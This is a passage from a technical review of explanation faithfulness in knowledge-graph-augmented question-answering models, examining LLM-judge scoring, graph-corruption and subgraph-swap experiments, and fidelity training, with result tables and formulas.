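The 2023 version of XplainLLM's questionnaire had an eighth statement, about whether the explanation contained irrelevant details, which produced the widest disagreement. The experts gave 0.85, GPT-4 0.69 and GPT-3.5 0.53, on a reversed scale where higher means less irrelevance. The later questionnaire omits this statement. The crowd workers found irrelevant details in only 4.54% of cases, although Chen and colleagues had classed the reason-elements as irrelevant in 31 of their 100 examples.

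*LMExplainer* includes an example in which a language model's evaluation mentions the problem but still gives full marks. Asked what might happen when someone is careless in setting a cup on a table, the model being explained chose "spillage". Its reason-elements were "cold day", "careless", "past can", "quite possible" and "written document". The explanation says that the person is careless and has quite possibly spilled things in the past, so spillage is likely.

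GPT-4 wrote that the elements had no clear relation to the question, but it rated all seven statements 3, including the one about accuracy. It justified its ratings partly on the grounds that the explanation fits common sense. GPT-3.5 also gave seven 3s. It wrote that the irrelevant elements had led it to give one statement a neutral rating, but none of its ratings was neutral.

Chen and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that doesn't depend on ratings. In the 2023 version, they gave GPT-3.5 the why-choose explanations along with the questions, and its accuracy rose from 72.3% to 75.0%. With two other prompting methods, it rose by 2.2 percentage points. They take this as a sign that an understanding of one model's decisions can transfer to another model.

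Each explanation argues for an option chosen by a combined model that was right 77.3% of the time, so GPT-3.5 could have improved just by choosing that option more often. If it had always done so, it would have scored 77.3%. The gain shows that the explanations contain helpful hints about the correct answer, but they would contain the same hints even if their reasons were invented.

### Language models as judges of faithfulness

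Researchers still use language models this way. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) uses OpenAI's o3 model to score whether a piece of reasoning contains all the relevant information and is consistent with the final answer. The paper calls this faithfulness. To check the scores, it compares several language-model judges on 16 outputs and adds a small manual evaluation.

How well such judges work depends partly on whether the text they are given contains the information they need, as it does in *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026). Mittal and Arike took 450 maths solutions in which people had approved every step, and replaced one step in each with a plausible but illogical version. Three language models then judged whether that step followed from the ones before it. OpenAI's o4-mini caught 92.0% of the bad steps and wrongly rejected 10.4% of the original ones. DeepSeek-V3.1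 caught 94.7% but rejected 29.6% of the originals, so part of its success came from rejecting more steps overall. When asked to find the error in a whole solution, the judges reported errors in 40% to 55% of flawless solutions.

Mittal and Arike also deleted steps from the maths solutions and asked the judges to rate how complete the reasoning was, from 0 to 4. Even with 70% of the middle steps gone, the average rating was around 3. This matters for XplainLLM because its debugger-score includes completeness, and an explanation can read smoothly while leaving out most of what the model did. A careful reader could have noticed the gaps in the maths solutions, but a reader of an XplainLLM explanation cannot tell which parts of the computation are missing.

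Better judges could close much of the gap on the maths task, and models newer than these three may already have done so. But they would not solve the debugger-score's problem, because the prompt doesn't contain the necessary evidence.

Some researchers avoid this by introducing a known cause. They add a hint to the prompt, keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, and ask the judge only whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint's influence. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) instead inserts a thought into the model's reasoning and shows the judge both that thought and the model's later explanation. The judge only has to compare two texts because the cause is already known. Judges still make mistakes on tasks like this. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a language-model judge agreed with human labels on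 80% of 100 cases.

The choice of judge can also change the result. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared three methods on 10,276 cases in which 12 models had switched to a hinted answer. A search for set phrases classed 74.4% of the reasoning texts as faithful. Passing the remaining cases to a panel of three language models raised this to 82.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4, judging on its own, classed 69.7% as faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked as the most faithful of the 12 models under the phrase search and panel together, but seventh under Claude.

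Much of the disagreement came from hints that appealed to someone's opinion. In 883 of those cases, the phrase search and panel accepted a text that Claude rejected, and the reverse happened only twice. Young attributes this to different standards. Mentioning the hint often satisfied the phrase search, whereas Claude had instructions to check whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. Both standards are called faithfulness, so readers need the exact instructions to interpret a score.

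Shen and colleagues provide the most favourable evidence for language-model judges. They compared 11 ways of detecting unfaithful reasoning, including tests that alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes, and the judges generally matched specialists' labels most closely. The better of the two judging methods scored between 65 and 79 out of 100 on reasoning by two small open models, and between 42 and 71 on reasoning by GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The score penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Shen and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more convincing text, which makes unfaithfulness harder to spot.

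However, the comparison favours judges that read the reasoning, because the labels also came from people who read it. If a piece of reasoning looked sound but had no effect on the answer, the specialists could have labelled it faithful, and a test that correctly found no effect would then have scored lower. Shen and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether the signs they relied on match the models' actual decision processes. Sun describes validating faithfulness measures in general as an open problem, because each measure relies on its own assumptions and the conclusions vary between tasks and models.

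A test that includes the explained model can still use a language model. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), a language model reads an input, the explained model's output and an explanation, then predicts the explained model's outputs on new inputs. The score is the share of predictions that match the actual outputs, so even a persuasive explanation scores badly if it leads to wrong predictions.

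The judges can also be tested. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) edits facts stored inside a model, so that the experimenters know which of two explanations matches what the model now relies on. A good measure should score that explanation higher. For the debugger-score, this would mean giving GPT-4-turbo two equally sensible explanations of the same answer, only one of them faithful, and checking whether it scores the faithful one higher more often than chance.

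## Corrupting the facts in the graph

If a model relies on the facts in its graph, replacing them with false ones should lower its accuracy. Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested this on combined models in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*. They trained each model with ConceptNet, altered every link in the graph without retraining the model, and compared its accuracy with the original and altered graphs. None of XplainLLM's quality scores involved rerunning the explained model with an altered graph.

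### Explanations from graph paths

Both question-answering models they tested use attention to choose paths through the graph as explanations. Their text encoder is BERT-base, which is older and smaller than RoBERTa-large. One model uses a relation network (RN), a fairly simple graph encoder. The other uses a multi-hop graph relation network (MHGRN), which Feng, Chen and colleagues designed to be easier to interpret than most graph encoders (*Scalable Multi-Hop Relational Reasoning for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering*, 2020).

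MHGRN sends information along whole paths of several links and gives each path an attention weight:

α(path) ∝ exp(f(c_1, s) + Σ_t δ(r_t, s) + Σ_t τ(r_t, r_t+1) + g(c_2, s))

Here *s* is the text encoder's output for the question and option, c_1 and c_2 are the types of the path's first and last nodes (from the question, from the option or from neither), and r_t is the relation at step *t*. The small trained networks *f*, *δ* and *g* score node types and relations given the text, and *τ* is a table of learned scores for pairs of consecutive relations.

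Feng and colleagues explain an answer by taking the option concept with the highest attention and finding the highest-weighted path that leads to it. For a question about where a child likely sits at a desk, they suggest that the path from "child" through AtLocation to "classroom", then through Synonym to "schoolroom", is evidence for the answer "schoolroom".

The formula does not include the concept in the middle of that path, so replacing "classroom" with "bathtub" would leave the weight the same. The first concept can still affect the answer through the information it sends, and the question's wording has an effect through *s*. But "classroom", which makes the path sound sensible, plays no part in its selection. This kind of explanation depends heavily on the relations, so it makes sense to test what happens when they are wrong.

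### Five ways to alter every link

Raman and colleagues used four simple alterations. Applied to the triple (child, AtLocation, classroom), they work as follows:

- Relation swapping exchanges AtLocation with the relation of another randomly chosen link.
- Relation replacement puts in whichever relation fits "child" and "classroom" worst.
- Edge rewiring keeps "child" and AtLocation but replaces "classroom" with a concept that has no link to "child".
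- Edge deletion removes the link, and continues until only ten links remain in the whole graph.

The fifth alteration uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a reward. At each step, the procedure picks a concept at random. The program then chooses one of the concept's links and replaces its relation with one of those that fit worst. The reward is higher when the frozen model's predicted probabilities are closer to the correct answers, so the program learns to make the graph nonsensical in ways that keep the model accurate.

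To measure how much meaning an altered graph retains, Raman and colleagues used a separate model trained to estimate how likely a triple is to belong in the original graph. The aggregated triple score (ATS) is the average of these estimates:

ATS = (1/|T′|) Σ s_G(e_1, r, e_2)

The sum runs over all the triples in the altered graph, |T′| is their number, and s_G is the estimate for one triple, between 0 and 1. ConceptNet itself scores 0.94 rather than 1 because the estimates are imperfect. The score does not measure missing facts. A graph with only ten triples left still scores 0.93 because those ten are unaltered. Two other scores, which compare the pattern of connections, change when triples are deleted.

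### Accuracy with false facts

The two test sets gave very different results. CommonsenseQA comes from ConceptNet, while OpenBookQA consists of elementary science questions that come with a separate collection of science facts. These are the results for MHGRN, with accuracy in per cent:

| Graph | CommonsenseQA accuracy | CommonsenseQA ATS | OpenBookQA accuracy | OpenBookQA ATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
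| No graph | 53.41 | – | 62.00 | – |
| True graph | 57.21 | 0.940 | 68.00 | 0.934 |
| Relations swapped | 53.42 | 0.831 | 67.30 | 0.857 |
| Worst-fitting relations | 52.22 | 0.329 | 67.60 | 0.269 |
| Links rewired | 52.22 | 0.505 | 67.00 | 0.620 |
| All but ten links deleted | 51.00 | 0.933 | 67.60 | 0.923 |
| Learned alteration | 55.52 | 0.314 | 67.70 | 0.248 |

RN showed the same pattern. On CommonsenseQA it fell from 56.87% to between 52% and 54% with the simple alterations and to 55.21% with the learned one. On OpenBookQA it stayed within half a point of its original 66.80%.

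In the slides for their 2021 conference talk, Raman and colleagues conclude that these models do not use graph information in a way that makes sense to humans. The slides show accuracy only for OpenBookQA. The CommonsenseQA results fit that conclusion less well, because every simple alteration removed the graph's entire benefit. Swapping relations alone did this, so the model must have been using the relations somehow.

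Partial corruption did less damage. With worst-fitting relations, MHGRN's accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell to the level it had without a graph once 60% of the links had changed. With swapped relations, it fell that far only when all the links had changed.

The learned alteration lowered accuracy by 1.69 percentage points compared with the true graph, or about 21 of the 1,241 test questions. Raman and colleagues describe the resulting accuracy as "slightly worse", but the true graph adds only 3.80 points, so the alteration removed nearly half of that gain.

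On OpenBookQA, deleting almost every link lowered MHGRN's accuracy by 0.4 points, or two of the 500 test questions. This is weak evidence that the model ignores what the graph contains, because the graph encoder's output was contributing little to begin with. When Raman and colleagues replaced that entire output with zeros in another test, MHGRN still scored 66.40%, well above the 62.00% for a text encoder without a graph. The output therefore added only about 1.6 points when the model answered the questions, so false facts in the graph had little accuracy to reduce.

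The other 4.4 points must come from something else. Training with a graph may have produced a better text encoder, or the difference may be partly luck. When Feng and colleagues repeatedly trained RoBERTa-large on OpenBookQA without a graph, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.4 points. This variation affects any comparison with a separately trained model, but not the comparison between true and altered graphs, which uses the same frozen model for both.

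The OpenBookQA results are therefore weak evidence about whether MHGRN understands relations. They are stronger evidence against its explanations, because a path through the graph cannot account for most of the model's answers if the model gets nearly as many right without any graph output. The graph encoder did matter on CommonsenseQA, where replacing its output with zeros lowered MHGRN's accuracy to 53.99%.

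### The signal in the learned alteration

The learned alteration is the best evidence that the model doesn't depend on what relations mean to people. In one CommonsenseQA question, James chose not to print some cards because he wanted to be more personal, and the task is to say what type he chose. The true graph contains the triple (print, Antonym, handwritten), which is a reasonable clue. The learned alteration changes it to (print, NotDesires, handwritten), which is useless to a person. A graph full of such triples still preserved about half of the true graph's benefit.

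The meaning scores support the same conclusion. The graph with swapped relations retained far more meaning than the one with learned alterations (0.831 against 0.314) but gave lower accuracy. If the model used relations roughly as people do, the graph with swapped relations should have given higher accuracy.

However, the learned alteration does more than corrupt the graph. It scored 3.3 points higher than worst-fit replacement on CommonsenseQA, although both alterations only replaced relations and left the graph with about equally little meaning. The difference has to come from which wrong relations the program chose, and it chose them because they helped the model answer correctly. MHGRN represents NotDesires as one of 34 labels, each with its own learned numbers. A program with access to the reward could therefore find labels that raise the scores of correct options, even if those labels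 make no sense to a human reader.

So the experiment shows that a graph can help the model without making sense to people. But the simple alterations show that, at least on CommonsenseQA, the model would not do as well with just any false graph. Raman and colleagues also suggest that some altered graphs do well because ConceptNet contains wrong relations that an alteration can happen to correct. That may be true of individual links, but it seems unlikely to explain the success of a graph in which almost every relation fits badly.

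Average accuracy also doesn't show how individual answers changed. MHGRN's score on OpenBookQA fell by 0.3 points after the learned alteration. A similar drop could occur if one or two right answers had become wrong, or if 50 right answers had become wrong and 49 wrong ones had become right. In the second case, the graph would affect many answers, and an explanation based on it might be faithful for some of them.

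Two sets of answers can have the same average accuracy but differ on many questions. Wang and colleagues trained their link-counting model more than once and found that two runs were both right on only 69% of the CommonsenseQA questions. Since the model averages about 74.5%, each run must have correctly answered roughly another 5% of all the questions that the other run got wrong. Zhai and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing answers question by question when they cut off a model's text encoder. Swapping in another question's subgraph is a harsher test of the graph than corrupting its facts, because a corrupted subgraph still contains the right question's concepts.

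### Counting links

Wang and colleagues' work suggests how a graph could help even if its facts don't make sense. Besides the model with learned link weights, they built a simpler one that counts the links of each type for each answer option. A small network then turns these counts into the graph's part of the score.

With RoBERTa-large as the text encoder, the plain counter scored 73.6% on CommonsenseQA, or 74.1% when it also counted two-link combinations. MHGRN scored 71.1% and QA-GNN 73.4%. On OpenBookQA, the version with learned weights scored 70.3%, MHGRN 66.9% and QA-GNN 67.8%.

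Wang and colleagues also pruned MHGRN in the work that showed concept identities were dispensable. In QA-GNN, the parts that encode relations and node types were hard to remove, but much of the machinery that computes attention was dispensable. This raises doubts about whether XplainLLM's attention-based reason-elements are faithful.

Counting links would explain the CommonsenseQA results rather well. Random swaps change how many links of each type surround an option, so the counts no longer help identify the right one, even if many of the new triples are plausible. Rewiring and deletion remove the links altogether. The learned alteration can make the counts useful again by choosing labels that the frozen model scores highly. This explanation doesn't require the model to use the meaning of a fact, but the results don't prove that MHGRN counts links.

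CommonsenseQA may also make counting unusually effective, because the option the crowd worker made up need not have the ConceptNet link that the other four share. A model that checked only for that link could often rule out that option without knowing anything about the question.

Even for a counter, an explanation that ranked links by their learned weights would put the least decisive ones first. Wang and colleagues list the link types with the highest weights and say that these can contribute more to the final score. The top nine all connect two concepts from the question. The question is the same for every option, so these links should add about the same amount to each option's score and do little to decide between them. The highest-weighted type that involves an option is an "is" link between an option concept and a question concept, with a weight of 0.31, compared with 0.96 at the top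 of the list.

Raman and colleagues also tested recommender systems, including RippleNet, which uses a graph of facts about films to recommend them. Swapping all the relations left its accuracy score at 97.46, but deleting nearly all the links lowered it to 90.22, below the 91.30 it got without a graph. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a wider set of tests in *KG4RecEval* and found that removing or randomly distorting the facts did not necessarily make recommendations less accurate.

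Language models that receive graph facts in the prompt are more selective about which facts they use. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, found that replacing facts off the answer path had almost no effect, while removing the answer path eliminated most of the graph's benefit. Sourav, Baibakova and colleagues (2026), in *The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis*, shuffled the relations in graphs about battery materials. Gemini 2.5 Flash's output then reflected the relations less well, while Llama-3.1-70B's output hardly changed.

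### Ratings of the paths

Raman and colleagues also asked people to rate MHGRN's explanations. For each dataset, they sampled 30 questions that the model had answered correctly, with the true graph and with the learned alteration. They took the highest-weighted path for every option and had three people rate its readability (whether the path makes sense) and its usability (whether it is relevant to the question and option). The average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, were low for both graphs:

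| Dataset and graph | Readability | Usability |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, true graph | 0.360 | 0.081 |
| CommonsenseQA, altered graph | 0.353 | 0.115 |
| OpenBookQA, true graph | 0.357 | 0.111 |
| OpenBookQA, altered graph | 0.199 | 0.100 |

On CommonsenseQA, raters scored the paths from the altered graph higher for usability. This is weak evidence, because the difference is small and the raters' agreement was only 0.19, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The clearest difference is in readability on OpenBookQA, where altering the graph made the paths harder to understand.

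The low usability of the true paths is stronger evidence against the explanations, but it too may reflect which paths the raters were given. They judged a path for every option, so four out of five paths on CommonsenseQA led to a wrong answer. Even a good path to "furniture store" may seem irrelevant to where a child sits at a desk. Ratings for the chosen options alone would have been a fairer test of the explanations a user would see.

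Raman and colleagues say that MHGRN successfully used all of these paths while people struggled to. The people's ratings support the claim about people, but the only evidence that MHGRN used the paths is that its answers were correct. A text encoder without a graph gets 53% of CommonsenseQA right, so MHGRN may have reached many of the 30 answers without using the paths.

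## Swapping graphs between questions and cutting off the text encoder

MHGRN may have answered many questions correctly without using the paths given as its explanations. Aglionby and Teufel see this risk whenever a model combines a text encoder with a graph encoder but its explanations come from the graph encoder alone, because the text encoder can answer many commonsense questions without a graph.

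### A text score and a graph score

Suppose that a model scores two options of the river question by adding a text score and a graph score:

| Option | Text score | Graph score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| waterfall | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| bridge | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Waterfall scores 1.7 points higher than bridge overall, although its graph score is 0.3 lower. Without the graph, waterfall would have led by 2.0. An explanation from the graph encoder would still list the highest-weighted nodes in waterfall's subgraph as reasons for choosing waterfall.

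The link-counting model of Wang and colleagues adds its two scores in this way, so readers can see how much each part contributed. QA-GNN and MHGRN instead feed the outputs of both encoders into a small network, which can combine them in more complicated ways. For example, it might give the graph weight only when two options are nearly tied on the text alone. The text and graph then have no fixed shares of the score, so researchers have to change the model or its input to find out how much the graph matters.

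The text also enters the graph encoder. In QA-GNN, the added node for the question and option starts as the text encoder's output and exchanges messages with the other nodes in every layer. If that output already favours "waterfall", the added node can raise that option's final score without any contribution from ConceptNet triples.

In MHGRN, the text only helps set the weights of paths and nodes. Aglionby and Teufel expect this to make faithful explanations easier to get, because any reasoning in the text encoder has to show up as weight on a path that a reader can see. This may be too optimistic, because the text encoder reads the answer option along with the question and could encode whether the option is right in the pattern of weights, whatever the paths contain.

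Yasunaga and colleagues are more hopeful about the graph, which they think can give the model a "scaffold" for reasoning about the entities in a question. They trained QA-GNN to carry out logical queries on a knowledge graph, some with negation or several links, and it did much better than a language model alone. So the graph encoder can use a graph when the task is about the graph itself. But on CommonsenseQA, the text encoder can find many of the answers without the graph.

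### The swap test

Aglionby and Teufel assume that if the graph encoder does most of the reasoning, a large change to its input should affect the model greatly. They shuffled the subgraphs between questions, so that the river question might get the subgraph for a question about music. Because an irrelevant subgraph is uninformative or even misleading, a model that reasoned mainly from the graph should do no better than chance. They take the graph explanations to be more faithful the closer the accuracy comes to chance.

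They ran every experiment with ten random seeds, which vary the chance elements of training, and averaged the results. All the models used RoBERTa-large as the text encoder. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Model and test set | Own subgraphs | Swapped subgraphs |
|---|---|---|
| QA-GNN, CommonsenseQA | 70.26 | 69.72 |
| MHGRN, CommonsenseQA | 69.71 | 69.07 |
| QA-GNN, OpenBookQA | 62.98 | 65.24 |
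| MHGRN, OpenBookQA | 65.98 | 65.50 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. On CommonsenseQA, QA-GNN's accuracy fell by 0.54 percentage points, or about seven of the 1,241 test questions. Ten runs may be too few to detect a small effect, but the spread between seeds suggests that the true loss is no more than about 1.5 points. On OpenBookQA, QA-GNN did better with the wrong subgraphs, but its accuracy had a standard deviation of about three points between seeds, so the improvement is probably due to chance.

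The results also cast some doubt on the benefit that earlier papers attributed to the graph. Yasunaga and colleagues reported 73.4% for QA-GNN and 68.7% for its text encoder alone. Aglionby and Teufel used the same main training settings but got 70.26% with the right subgraphs, and even with the wrong subgraphs their models scored a point higher than the 68.7% reported for the text encoder. Some of the published gain may therefore come from differences between training runs, or from adding a graph encoder at all, rather than from the facts in the graph.

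### What retraining leaves open

Aglionby and Teufel retrained the models for each experiment. The instructions for their code, *faithful kg qa explanations* (2022), confirm that they both trained and tested the models on swapped subgraphs. The QA-GNN models that scored 69.72% were therefore never trained on questions paired with their own subgraphs, and this training would have pushed them to ignore the graph.

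The swap test thus compares models trained with useful subgraphs to models trained without them. It shows that a model can reach this accuracy without useful subgraphs, but not that a model trained with them ignores them. The text encoder and the graph often supply the same fact, so a model with access to both could take an answer from the graph that it would otherwise have taken from the text.

A more direct test would be to train QA-GNN on the right subgraphs, freeze it, swap the subgraphs only at test time and count how many individual answers change. Raman and colleagues came closest to this when they replaced the graph encoder's output with zeros in a frozen MHGRN. Its score on CommonsenseQA fell by 3.2 points, so it relied on its graph a little, though its text encoder was weaker than the one Aglionby and Teufel used.

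Retraining has the advantage of letting the model adapt to swapped subgraphs, whereas a frozen model may fail on them simply because it has never seen such a mismatch. But Aglionby and Teufel's conclusion, that the graph encoder has minimal influence on the final answer, is about models trained on the right subgraphs. The experiment makes that conclusion plausible but doesn't establish it. It does show that a combined model's high accuracy is no evidence that it used the graph.

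### Removing the text encoder's influence

Aglionby and Teufel then changed the models to make them rely more on the graph encoder. First they removed the direct connection from the text encoder to the small network that produces the final score. Then they froze the text encoder, so that it kept its general knowledge of language but could not learn the task. Without training on the task, RoBERTa-large's output gave accuracy only just above chance on both test sets.

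| Model and test set | Change | Own subgraphs | Swapped subgraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| QA-GNN, CommonsenseQA | Direct connection removed | 64.68 | 60.68 |
| | Text encoder also frozen | 30.46 | 19.50 |
| MHGRN, CommonsenseQA | Direct connection removed | 24.66 | 19.64 |
| | Text encoder also frozen | 24.45 | 19.76 |
| QA-GNN, OpenBookQA | Direct connection removed | 52.36 | 53.66 |
| | Text encoder also frozen | 40.70 | 25.26 |
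| MHGRN, OpenBookQA | Direct connection removed | 42.56 | 31.96 |
| | Text encoder also frozen | 41.04 | 36.00 |

Aglionby and Teufel give chance as 25% for both test sets, but CommonsenseQA has five options, so chance there is 20%. This correction makes their CommonsenseQA results clearer than they suggest, because with both changes the two models fall almost exactly to chance on swapped subgraphs and score above chance on the correct ones.

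With the direct connection removed, QA-GNN still answered 60.68% of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly using the wrong subgraphs, presumably because the added node carried the text encoder's output into the graph encoder. Only freezing the text encoder brought accuracy down to chance. For MHGRN on CommonsenseQA, removing the connection caused the full drop in accuracy and freezing the text encoder changed almost nothing, as Aglionby and Teufel had predicted from how the model uses the text.

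MHGRN's results on OpenBookQA fit the prediction less well. Even with both changes, it scored 36% on swapped subgraphs, where chance is 25%. Scores across the ten runs had a standard deviation of about ten points, so perhaps some runs learned to get answers from the text through the path weights.

These changes reduce QA-GNN's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 70.26% to 30.46%, and MHGRN's from 69.71% to 24.45%. On OpenBookQA, the two models lose 22 and 25 points, respectively. Aglionby and Teufel accept that this is a substantial drop but consider faithful explanations particularly valuable. A developer might agree but still have little use for a faithful explanation of a model that gets about 70% of its answers wrong. The explanation also wouldn't show how the original QA-GNN chose its answers, since the two models work differently.

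Even the modified models don't guarantee a faithful explanation. An explanation still has to identify the nodes or links that mattered, and both models do this using attention weights, which Aglionby and Teufel did not test. They recommend methods designed to be faithful, such as GraphMask, which searches for links that a trained graph encoder does not need.

Better subgraphs might recover some of the lost accuracy. The Cambridge doctoral thesis *Selective contrastive explanations using knowledge graphs for commonsense question answering* (2025) describes a method that selects facts for the subgraph based on whether they appear in explanations of similar questions. These subgraphs gave up to 39% higher accuracy than those retrieved by the standard method.

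The thesis also compares faithful explanations from two models with minimal explanations that people built for school science questions. The average distance between them was 0.81, on a scale based on the number of edits needed to turn one graph into the other. Some of that distance reflects disagreement among people, who agreed only moderately on which facts were necessary (0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Still, a designer who gives up accuracy for faithfulness can't count on getting explanations that look sensible to people.

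A less drastic option is to keep the text encoder and report how much it contributed. The link counter of Wang and colleagues allows this and is at least as accurate as QA-GNN. An explanation of the river answer could then include the fact that the text favoured waterfall by 2.0 and the graph favoured bridge by 0.3. This would not explain the text's contribution, but readers would at least know that the graph nodes were not the reason for the answer.

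### The same problem in XplainLLM

XplainLLM has the direct connection that Aglionby and Teufel consider crucial to remove. Chen and colleagues' scoring formula feeds the language model's output directly into the last step, but the reason-elements come only from the attention weights. If that output is enough to determine the answer, the ranking of "enraged" and "abiogenesis" may have nothing to do with the choice of "unfeeling".

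The text could influence the answers even more here than in QA-GNN. Chen and colleagues trained both language models on CommonsenseQA, and freezing the text encoder is meant to prevent that kind of training. One of the two, Llama-3-8B, is also much larger and newer than RoBERTa-large, so it probably benefits less from a graph. A swap test would measure how much the subgraph affects the answers, but Chen and colleagues don't report one.

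The closest available evidence comes from *LMExplainer*, which uses the same scoring formula and compares models with and without a graph. On the CommonsenseQA test questions, Llama-2-7B scored 77.36% with the graph and 78.24% without it, so the plain model answered about 11 more questions correctly. On the development questions, which researchers use to tune a model, it scored higher with the graph, at 82.88% against 81.49%. It also scored higher with the graph on the OpenBookQA test, at 79.40% against 78.40%, a difference of five questions. These small differences in both directions are not evidence that the graph helped Llama-2-7B answer the questions.

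*LMExplainer* presents this as similar accuracy with an explanation added. But if the graph doesn't change accuracy, the nodes in the explanation probably didn't affect the answers, unless the graph corrected some answers and made about as many others wrong.

RoBERTa-large seemed to benefit much more. Its accuracy on the CommonsenseQA test rose from 70.19% to 77.31% with the graph. In Aglionby and Teufel's experiments, however, the wrong subgraphs worked about as well as the right ones, so a gain from adding a graph encoder may not come from the graph's facts. Testing this requires a comparison run with swapped subgraphs, which *LMExplainer* does not include.

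### Training the graph encoder to agree

Zhai and colleagues tried to make the graph encoder responsible for the answer without giving up accuracy. They begin with a measure called LM-KG Fidelity, which is the share of questions that a model answers in the same way with and without the text encoder's influence:

fidelity = (1/N) Σ_i [y_i = y′_i]

*N* is the number of questions, y_i is the full model's answer to question *i*, and y′_i is its answer with the text encoder cut off. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. If the answers match on 40 of 100 questions, the fidelity is 40%, regardless of how many answers are correct.

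Zhai and colleagues cut the text encoder off wherever it exchanges information with the graph encoder, and they do not retrain the model afterwards. Their measure therefore compares a single trained model's answers question by question, which the swap test does not do. As with other tests on frozen models, a low score could mean either that the graph encoder has little influence or that the final network breaks down when it loses an input it has always had.

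A high fidelity score is also ambiguous, because the graph can agree with the model's answer while having little influence on it. Suppose the graph score in the river example had favoured waterfall, not bridge, by 0.3. The model would choose waterfall with or without the text, so the question would count towards fidelity. But it would also choose waterfall without the graph, and the text would account for 2.0 of the 2.3 points between the options.

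To raise fidelity, Zhai and colleagues add a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = cross-entropy + λ · J(P, Q)

The cross-entropy is the usual penalty for giving the correct option a low probability. *P* stands for the full model's probabilities for the options, *Q* for its probabilities with the text encoder cut off, and λ sets how much agreement counts. *J* is based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are by comparing each with their average, *A*. With equal weights,

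J(P, Q) = ½ Σ_a P(a) ln(P(a)/A(a)) + ½ Σ_a Q(a) ln(Q(a)/A(a))

Suppose the only two options are waterfall and bridge. The full model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while the cut-off version gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The averages are 0.6 and 0.4, and *J* is about 0.086. If both versions gave the same probabilities, *J* would be zero.

Zhai and colleagues tested this training on QA-GNN, MHGRN and GreaseLM, a later combined model in which the text and graph encoders exchange information more closely. These are the test results in per cent:

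| Model and test set | Fidelity before | Fidelity after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-GNN, CommonsenseQA | 39.8 | 98.7 | 73.3 | 73.4 |
| GreaseLM, CommonsenseQA | 40.7 | 98.0 | 74.2 | 74.2 |
| MHGRN, CommonsenseQA | 51.0 | 95.0 | 71.1 | 71.2 |
| QA-GNN, OpenBookQA | 45.5 | 98.0 | 70.4 | 80.0 |
| GreaseLM, OpenBookQA | 62.7 | 99.6 | 71.6 | 82.4 |
| MHGRN, OpenBookQA | 73.0 | 97.4 | 67.4 | 66.6 |

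Zhai and colleagues give QA-GNN's starting fidelity on CommonsenseQA as 75.7% in their text but 39.8% in their table. The table's figure is consistent with the 58.9-point gain they report. They also compare their fidelity scores with figures for Aglionby and Teufel's frozen models. Most of those figures match Aglionby and Teufel's published accuracies, so they are probably accuracies rather than shares of matching answers and do not belong in the comparison.

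If Zhai and colleagues are interpreting these results correctly, designers no longer have to choose between accuracy and faithfulness. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA stayed the same, and two of the three models gained about ten points on OpenBookQA. That gain is surprisingly large, and baseline scores on OpenBookQA vary between papers. QA-GNN with RoBERTa-large scored 59.8% in *LMExplainer*, 63.0% in Aglionby and Teufel's tests and 70.4% in Zhai and colleagues' tests. All three scores are well below the 80.0% reported with the new training, so the training probably did help.

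### Whether agreement means the same reasoning

A fidelity of nearly 100% shows that the graph encoder almost always gives the same answer as the whole model, but not that it reasons the same way. Zhai and colleagues criticise other methods of explaining graph networks because the same outcome does not guarantee the same cause, yet their own measure compares only outcomes. The measure is also very close to what the new training term rewards, so a high score mostly shows that the training worked. The agreement is a real achievement because the test questions were new to the models, but one network can learn to reproduce another's answers by a quite different method.

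Here the two versions share most of their parts and training adjusts the whole model, so the gap between them can close in two ways. The full model may come to depend on the graph encoder, which is what Zhai and colleagues want, or the graph encoder may learn to reproduce answers that the text encoder still produces independently. Cutting off the graph encoder instead would help distinguish these cases. If the text encoder alone still gave the same answers, the model would have two sufficient sources for each answer, and an explanation from the graph would describe only one of them.

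It is also unclear where the graph encoder gets its answers. After the new training, QA-GNN's answers with and without the text encoder differ on only 1.3% of the CommonsenseQA questions, so its accuracy without the text encoder must be at least 72.1%. Aglionby and Teufel's QA-GNN, however, reached only 30.46% when it had to rely on the graph. Both used subgraphs from the same source, and the graph part of QA-GNN, with about 2.8 million parameters, could hardly have learned all the commonsense knowledge in RoBERTa-large, which has 340 million.

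Information from the text may still reach the prediction through the graph's nodes. Zhai and colleagues leave the node features unchanged when they cut off the text encoder, and they say those features come from RoBERTa-large encoding the question and option together. QA-GNN also gives each node a relevance score from a language model that takes the question and option as input. If the node features carry the text encoder's conclusions, the cut is incomplete, and the high fidelity partly measures the text encoder's agreement with itself.

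Even cutting off the text encoder completely would not show that the model uses the meaning of the facts. A graph encoder that only counted links could score 100% on this measure if its answers always matched the full model's. An explanation about water dropping from a waterfall would still be unfaithful, because the encoder would have used only the number of links.

### Removing the highest-weighted nodes

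Zhai and colleagues also tested whether the attention weights identify the nodes the model relies on. They removed the features of more and more nodes from the last layer of the graph encoder and plotted accuracy against the share removed, which they call sparsity. A steep fall in this fidelity-sparsity curve means that the model relied on the removed nodes. For the newly trained models, they compared removing nodes in order of attention weight with removing them at random. This is similar to the check missing from the XplainLLM papers.

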